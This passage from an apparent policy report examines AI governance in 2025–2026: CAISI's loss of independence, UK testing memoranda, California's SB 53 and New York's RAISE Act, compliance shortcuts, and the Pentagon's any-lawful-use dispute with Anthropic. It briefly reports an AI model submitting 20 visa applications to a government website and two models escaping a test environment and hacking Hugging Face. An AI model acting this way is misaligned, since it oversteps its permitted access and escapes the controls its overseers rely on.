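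Ropes & Gray cites no court decision to support its prediction. Its one example is a California scheme for certifying companies that sell AI to the state, which it says illustrates how a standard adopted for one purpose can set expectations across a market. The governor had ordered the scheme at most a few months earlier, so it had hardly had time to influence companies that do not sell to the state.

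The prediction is more convincing about commercial pressure, which the firm also mentions. An investor or insurer could ask a developer whether the government had reviewed its latest model. The secrecy would matter less because they would need only a yes or no, and a developer that had to keep answering no might decide to join. This would give the framework some influence over developers outside the group that helped shape it, without involving the courts.

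### The evaluator's independence

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gizmodo. CAISI was to continue its evaluations internally.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks them to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible, and praises its reports on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek's models are openly available, so CAISI did not need a confidential agreement to test them. Protecting American companies' secrets therefore cannot explain a halt that covered work of this kind.

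CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the agency had also lost its leadership. One director was hired and fired within days in April. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

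Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives a similar account, citing a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If that is right, the White House's role began before both the executive order and the May agreements. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but they agree on the main point.

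The centre may also have lost a more general protection. In August 2026 the Commerce Department removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026). The letter, which is mainly about the census and economic statistics, lists NIST among the bodies whose data could be affected but does not mention CAISI.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, though the story gives no example of this. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps add to its budget, which is only $10 million a year. But a centre that owed its budget to White House support would have a strong reason not to publish a result that embarrassed the White House.

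The testing agreements could not have prevented any of these changes, because they cover what a company gives the evaluator. The 2024 agreements did not require public reporting, so officials could stop it without any company's consent. As a result, the government's access to models has lasted through a change of president and spread to more companies, but the public can no longer see the test results.

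A statute could require the centre to publish, give its director a fixed term and specify who receives its findings. Officials could still ignore the law or leave a post empty, so it would not guarantee independence, but it would give outsiders legal requirements to enforce. Wyden could argue that the Commerce Department's changes might lead to breaches of federal law on the quality of government information, while Budd could only make a request when writing about CAISI's reports.

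### The UK's published memoranda

The 2024 US agreements and the UK's non-binding 2025 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all memoranda of understanding. The main differences are that the UK government has published its memoranda in full and that they cover both testing and public-sector adoption.

| Company | Testing and security | Public-sector adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work with the AI Security Institute on capabilities and security risks | Explore how its Claude models could improve public services |
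| OpenAI | Share technical information with the institute | Explore uses in areas such as justice, defence and education |
| Google DeepMind | Priority technical access to frontier models for the institute | Explore a version of Gemini for government departments |

An agreement that covers both testing and government purchasing gives a company a commercial reason to cooperate with testers, and gives the government a reason to avoid a dispute with a company whose products it hopes to use. The US arrangements separate the two more, because CAISI tests models and other agencies buy them, although CAISI also helps with evaluations for federal procurement.

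When agreements are published, a fourth developer can see what the first three promised, and a member of parliament can ask whether they kept those promises. But the UK documents describe cooperation in general terms, and publishing them does not oblige the institute to publish its test results.

The UK institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, according to the Associated Press story. However, ministers set up the UK institute in 2023 without a statute, so its independence also depends heavily on whichever government is in power.

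### Moves towards compulsory testing

The administration has come closest to a mandate on reporting incidents, not on testing models. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and said this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

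The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding between the president and the leading AI developers, which followed the voluntary Joint Commitment of September 2026 or formed part of it. It then extended the expectation to every AI company, including those that had not signed. If companies complied, this would be a very fast case of a voluntary agreement hardening into a rule. But the statement set out no penalty or means of enforcement, and a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one.

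Several proposals in Congress would go further. The Congressional Research Service lists a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released legislative principles that include a federal role in testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

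None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Senate draft includes the power to block a model, which is the kind of authority that section 3(c) disclaims, so the draft would replace a central feature of the framework instead of writing it into law. Legislators could still borrow the framework's review period or its definition of a covered model, but while the text remains secret, outsiders will struggle to tell whether they have.

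Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and were preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They take control in January 2027, but President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

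## How voluntary safety promises became law, and when a deal counts as compliance

While Congress debated testing, California and New York turned a different voluntary practice into law by requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains which severe risks a developer looks for in its models, what test results would count as dangerous and how the developer would respond. The table traces the idea through five documents.

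| Document | What a developer undertakes | What it added | What it dropped or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Publish a report on each major new model | Starting point | Starting point |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework as well | Risk thresholds and a promise to halt | Reporting on fairness and bias |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Give a framework to the regulator | Supervision under a binding law | Full publication |
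| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Publish a framework and follow it | Penalties of up to $1 million | The promise to halt |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | A state regulator that can make rules | Most of the penalties first passed |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the eight commitments published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing results. The reports would also disclose the companies' safety procedures, which is the closest the document comes to a framework. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company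 could have released a model as powerful as GPT-4 without reporting anything.

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a second set of promises, which the British and South Korean governments announced. They included all seven of the original companies and newcomers such as xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, repeats all eight of the 2023 commitments in the same order and nearly the same words. Both documents, for example, refer to "insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" (weights are the trained numbers that make up a model). This is direct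 evidence that the drafters used the first document as a template. They also shortened it. The 2023 commitments required reports to discuss a model's effects on fairness and bias, which the Seoul text does not mention.

The framework was new, and each company would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each would set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. A company could keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

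### The executive order and its revocation

The 2023 commitments also led towards federal regulation, but that regulation was short-lived. The White House was already developing an executive order when it announced the commitments, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 that October. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

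Part of the order's wording survives in California's SB 53. The order applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a measure of the total calculation used in training, and SB 53 uses the same words. Legislators probably carried the threshold over from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that also used it.

The promise to publish frameworks was less vulnerable to a change of president. Companies had made it at an international summit, so revoking a US order did not affect it. Taking down a published framework would also have attracted attention, whereas the reports under the order went to officials, so the public would not have noticed when they stopped. Finally, states could pass their own laws. Ending a state law takes another vote of the legislature, a court ruling or an Act of Congress. All of these factors would have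 helped the promise last, so we cannot tell from the history which mattered most.

### From promise to statute

The EU began with a statute, the AI Act, which is its main law on artificial intelligence. Negotiators settled the Act's text before the Seoul summit, and it already required providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do so. Signatories adopt a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Like the Seoul commitments, the code uses frameworks and risk thresholds, but that alone does not show that its drafters took the idea from Seoul.

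California's first attempt, SB 1047, went much further than publication. It would have required outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate frontier models. Legislators then wrote the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model above the computing threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten subjects. The subjects include risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for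 each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

SB 53 omits the Seoul promise to halt. It requires a company to describe how it decides whether to release a model, but does not say when the company must withhold one. The promise can still become enforceable indirectly. If a company's framework rules out releasing any model that crosses a certain threshold, and the company releases one anyway, it has broken state law. However, the company could rewrite the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less and write vague frameworks, which are harder to break.

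Anthropic, by contrast, told legislators in a letter of support that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill. Both effects are plausible, since the law makes it harder for a company to stop publishing altogether but does little to prevent it from publishing something weak.

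The evidence shows that legislators built SB 53 on what companies were already doing, but not that they drafted it from the Seoul text. The legislature found in the act that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The bill's co-sponsors described the duty as in line with companies' voluntary commitments, and its demands as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Neither the findings nor the co-sponsors mention the Seoul summit. The Assembly committee lists SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the experts' report as the bill's inspirations.

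Existing practice made the bill easier to defend, but legislators still weakened the parts that went beyond it. To meet objections, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Trade groups still objected that the law targeted large companies even though a small one could build a dangerous model.

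New York openly copied California. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

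Some safety advocates thought the changes had watered the act down considerably, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Unlike California, New York gave broad power to make rules to its Department of Financial Services, an experienced cybersecurity regulator, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department can therefore extend the requirements without a new statute. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

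### When one arrangement counts as compliance with another

A compliance shortcut is a legal provision that counts meeting one arrangement as meeting another legal duty. OpenAI proposed a broad one in August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat frontier developers as compliant with state requirements when they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already worked with CAISI and had just announced that it would sign the code, so it would have qualified under either condition.

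Lehane argued that the EU code already contained requirements similar to those California was considering, and that federal testers had security expertise and access to sensitive information that no state could match. In a separate post, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. These are reasonable points. A developer that reports the same incident to several governments in several formats has less staff time to fix the problem.

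The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called OpenAI's proposal an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage" and a way around California's law. Suppose that a state law has ten requirements and a company's federal agreement covers six of them. Without a shortcut, the company must meet all ten and do the paperwork for those six twice. With a shortcut limited to the overlap, it avoids the duplicate paperwork but must still meet the other four under state law. Under OpenAI's proposal, it would have been exempt from those four as well, so the state could have demanded no more than the terms the company had negotiated as a minimum.

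The problem could also grow over time. If the state later added an eleventh requirement, companies with an agreement could ignore it. Officials in Washington could also have renegotiated an agreement and made it weaker, which would have changed what California's law required in practice. Because CAISI's agreements are unpublished, the state's legislators might not have known.

SB 53 contains a much narrower shortcut. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting serious safety incidents if its standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then satisfy the state's reporting rules by declaring that it will follow the designated standard and meeting it. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. The shortcut does not affect the duty to publish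 a framework, which is in another section of the act. An agreement between CAISI and one company would not qualify, because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document.

Under this provision, a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable. If the office designates a guidance document and a developer chooses to follow it, the developer violates California law by failing to meet it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's act similarly lets a state office approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting.

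The text with the federal option dates from 5 September 2025, less than four weeks after OpenAI's letter. The timing suggests the letter may have influenced it, but other companies and trade groups were also lobbying, and the result was far from what OpenAI had asked for.

Another clause in SB 53 gives individual deals more weight. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract prohibited a company from disclosing something that SB 53 requires it to publish, that company would not have to publish it, but companies without such a contract still would. Because the conflict has to be strict, a contract that only made compliance inconvenient should not be enough.

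### What signing the EU code does

The EU code also offers a shortcut to compliance, but a company has to do more than sign it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Commission confirmed the code in August 2025 as an official way to comply with the AI Act, and that observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. One of the code's stated purposes is to let the AI Office assess the companies that rely on it.

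| Shortcut | What qualifies | Which duties it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposal | Signing the EU code or a safety agreement with a US agency | California's requirements for frontier developers |
| SB 53 | Meeting a federal standard that the state has designated | Incident reporting only |
| EU code | Following the chapters that the company signed | The AI Act duties that those chapters address |

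The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews (2025). Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still comply with the act and show by other means that it does.

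xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It therefore has to find another way to demonstrate that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright. Companies that decline to sign do not get the legal certainty that signatories enjoy, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

The benefits of signing pressured companies to accept a voluntary code, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company can decline, at least if it is willing to argue its own case to the regulator. A smaller company with fewer lawyers might find it cheaper to accept the code's terms, including any it thought went beyond the law. The first year revealed little about the consequences of refusing because enforcement began later. The AI Office was to gain its powers in 2026 for new models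 and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

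Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that start-ups often could not absorb compliance costs that large companies could. For now, SB 53 limits this effect by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its framework duty. Kimura's concern would become more serious if California lowered that threshold or applied the new duties to every frontier developer.

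### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. It has four points:

1. Controls that track a model's capabilities and whether it behaves as its developer intends.
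2. Internal staff with enough authority to check that those controls work.
3. Independent audits by outsiders.
4. A board committee that reviews progress.

Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Its promise of independent audits goes beyond SB 53, from which California had removed an audit requirement a year earlier. But California can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, while a company that skips an audit promised under the agreement mainly risks its reputation.

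The signatories and their critics disagree about what the agreement will lead to. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions remained open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the harm. Duball described the agreement as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose.

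California's experience suggests that voluntary promises can lead to a law, since legislators there cited voluntary practice as a reason to make it compulsory. But a pledge can also satisfy enough people to prevent a law, as in the model of voluntary offers. The companies' conduct will be better evidence of their intentions than their remarks at the signing, since a company that sees the commitment as a first step has little reason to oppose a bill requiring the same four checks. If the companies publish audits of differing quality, legislators could also argue, as they did in SB 53, that a useful practice needs a common standard.

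Meanwhile, companies have continued to sign pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed in December 2026 to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III.

### Whether federal law will override the states

In the United States, the duty to publish a framework still rests on state law, which valid federal law can override (pre-emption). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not cancel any state law by itself. The administration would have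 to win in court, or Congress would have to act.

Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws had failed by the end of September 2026, but the Senate's draft AI bill contains another. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

One possible compromise is to adopt California's rules nationally and bar states from adding to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) opposes this because SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies do what they publish, so California would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom's own assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough". A weak state law leaves other states free to try something stronger, as New York did when it gave a regulator power to make rules, but the compromise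 would remove that option.

Congress could also override the state laws without replacing them. Companies would probably keep their frameworks for a while, since they have already written them and the EU would still require one. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI's governance framework already covers risks as California's act defines them. But no state attorney general could then fine a company for ignoring what it had published.

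## How a term in one AI contract becomes a government purchasing rule

Governments can also set rules for AI companies through what they agree to buy. Starting in late 2025, US officials tried this with the any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use an AI system for any purpose the law allows, even if the vendor's policy forbids it. The Pentagon demanded the term from Anthropic and then ordered its staff to put it in every AI contract. Two months later, civilian officials proposed a similar rule but dropped it after public comment.

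| Date | Event | What happened to the term |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic's prototype agreement | The company's limits on two uses stay in place |
| Autumn 2025 | Talks about a new military platform | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 9 January 2026 | Pentagon AI strategy memo | Officials must put it in every AI contract within 180 days |
| 27 February 2026 | Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs | OpenAI accepts it, with references to existing law |
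| 6 March 2026 | Draft clause for civilian agencies | The draft includes it |
| 17 June 2026 | Revised civilian clause | Officials remove it |
| 19 October 2026 | Final civilian clause takes effect | It does not appear to have returned |

### How the route of purchase affects the terms

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (2026) that a vendor's power to restrict how the government uses its product depends on the purchasing route, the type of contract and the negotiated terms.

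Under a standard federal contract, the government can order changes or end the contract when it chooses. A contractor that objects must normally keep working and claim money afterwards, according to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Vendors have some influence at the start, because purchasing rules have generally directed agencies to accept the usual licence for commercial software if it is lawful and meets their needs. A company's usage policy can become part of the contract along with that licence.

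An other transaction agreement has no such defaults, so a company has only the remedies and termination rights it negotiated. This can favour a vendor whose product the government badly wants, but it can leave a vendor that negotiated in a hurry with very little protection.

A model can also reach the government inside another contractor's product. Anthropic's Claude, for example, runs on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, which the defence contractor Palantir supplies. The developer then has a commercial agreement with the contractor, and the contractor has a separate one with the government. A restriction in the developer's agreement with the Pentagon may therefore not apply when the military uses the same model through Palantir. To know what the military may do with a model, one would have to read every contract in the chain from the developer to the military.

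### From one negotiation to a Pentagon policy

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year other transaction agreement for prototype work, worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for defence work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance despite these limits.

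That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

While negotiations were still under way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo on 9 January 2026. It gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services that the department buys. The memo also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering the safeguards built into a model as well as the wording of its contract.

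The new policy reversed the part of Anthropic's agreement that the company cared about most, turning the department's demand, rather than the company's limits, into a rule. The demand may not have started with Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for the risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a national security system. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

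Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the military and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from all commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence.

### The arguments over a vendor's limits

The government's main argument is that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations, because elected leaders and the officers under them answer for those operations and the company's executives do not. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders proposed in December that the department call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander could hardly rely on a tool if using it during an attack might require calling the company that made it.

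The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had little practical ability to exercise a veto. The company cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it. Its usage policy was purely a contractual limit, and Anthropic might never have found out if the military had broken it. A contract can still influence behaviour, because officials who intend to comply will avoid a prohibited use even if nobody can catch them.

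Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, US agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. People could study only a limited number of those records by hand, but a model could combine them into profiles of millions of Americans, and each step might be lawful. Anthropic defended the limit on weapons by saying that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause.

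The reliability argument could weaken as models improve, and the department could test it, but the surveillance argument would apply even to a perfect model because it concerns a gap in the law. One vendor's refusal does not close that gap, since the department can buy another company's model. Both sides therefore had a reason to want Congress to decide. Anthropic would want the limit to apply to its competitors, and the department would want to avoid negotiating the question with each supplier.

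### A ban the vendor can invoke and a law the government interprets

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the announcement about Anthropic. The parts it published allow any lawful use, then refer to existing laws and policies on surveillance, intelligence and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the contract refers to these rules "as they exist today". It did not publish the full text or identify the type of contract, so outsiders cannot tell how the contract would work if the rules change.

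In response to the agreement, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On 2 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment. Under the new wording, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals, consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

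Tillipman argues that the two companies differed mainly over who would interpret the limits. Anthropic wanted express prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits defined by laws and policies that the government interprets. If the government changes its reading of a surveillance law, what OpenAI's contract allows in practice may change without an amendment.

The word "intentionally" leaves further room for dispute. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise a foreign network's messages, and the summary includes details about 500 Americans who wrote to the network. The department could say it never intended to monitor them. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results, or requiring special handling when they appear. Anthropic's prohibition would not have settled the case either, because the parties could have disagreed about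 whether 500 people amounted to mass surveillance.

OpenAI's stronger protection may be technical. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances.

| Limit | Who decides whether a use is allowed | What the vendor can do about a prohibited use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's express prohibitions | Either side can point to the wording | Object, seek a remedy or stop supplying the model |
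| OpenAI's references to existing law | The government, at least at first | Dispute the government's reading afterwards |
| OpenAI's technical controls | OpenAI, while it runs the system | Block the use as it happens |

Tillipman points out that OpenAI's control over its systems could restrict the military more than Anthropic's proposed terms would have. This control could also conflict with the any-lawful-use term if the system blocked a lawful request. Altman told employees that he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that the protection depends on how much the department wants the product. He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

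### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls this way of governing military AI "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. Contracts do not go through the public debate that legislation does, and they bind only the companies that sign them. The parties can also rewrite them quickly. OpenAI negotiated its agreement in a few days and amended it in response to public anger rather than a formal legal review.

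Remedies are another weakness. A contractor can normally get compensation months or years later, but neither compensation nor ending the contract undoes an unlawful act of surveillance. In wartime, a company may not even be able to end the contract. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

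The Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes bind the government regardless of a contract's terms. But Tillipman worries that officials and vendors are deciding in private how those laws apply to new AI capabilities. The administration was also simplifying its standard purchasing rules, which left officials and vendors more to settle in each negotiation. She considers the government's failure to secure transparency, audit rights and safeguards more important than whether Anthropic or the Pentagon should have won.

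The spread of the any-lawful-use term adds to this criticism. A department can issue a memo applying its preferred term to every supplier, while a vendor's safeguards apply only to its own contracts. Regulation by contract may therefore spread permissions for the government more easily than limits on it.

### Whether the term is now standard at the Pentagon

The term has been official policy since January 2026, and the deadline passed in July. But the texts of defence AI agreements often remain private, which makes it hard to know what individual contracts contain. The excerpts OpenAI has published show that it accepted the term but added conditions. Other vendors may have negotiated their own conditions.

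The department also kept bargaining after Hegseth's deadline. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The email does not show whether the department was ready to relax the term or Anthropic was ready to accept it, but it suggests that officials had room to negotiate the details.

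### What the courts decided about bargaining power

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. The district court in California considered the designation under a defence procurement law. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered the other, under a 2018 supply-chain law that sends challenges straight to that court, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the two designations rested on separate legal authority.

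On 27 August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. It found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. No statute that Hegseth cited allowed him to bar defence contractors from unrelated business with the company.

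The ruling did not prohibit the any-lawful-use term. The court accepted that the department could choose its AI vendors, and its order left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Officials can therefore still tell a company to accept the term or lose the sale, but under this ruling they cannot also punish it for arguing in public.

That distinction affects how much pressure the government can apply. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone, at least ten times the agreement's value. A company willing to give up a $200 million contract to keep its limits might well abandon them to avoid that larger loss. The threat can also affect vendors outside the dispute. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar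 treatment without any findings or process.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges questioned at a May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

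The Pentagon's case against Anthropic could also apply to other vendors. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael argued in a memo of 2 March that the company could "attempt to disable" its model or change how it behaves during military operations. Other developers also train the models they supply, so officials could raise the same fear about them. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company.

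In September the appeals court upheld the designation it was reviewing, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. According to MeriTalk, the designation stops military contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. For now, a vendor that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks losing its contract and being excluded from some defence work, although the August ruling limits what further action officials can take.

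### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) maintains standard contracts that many civilian agencies use. In March 2026 it released a draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft would give the government an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

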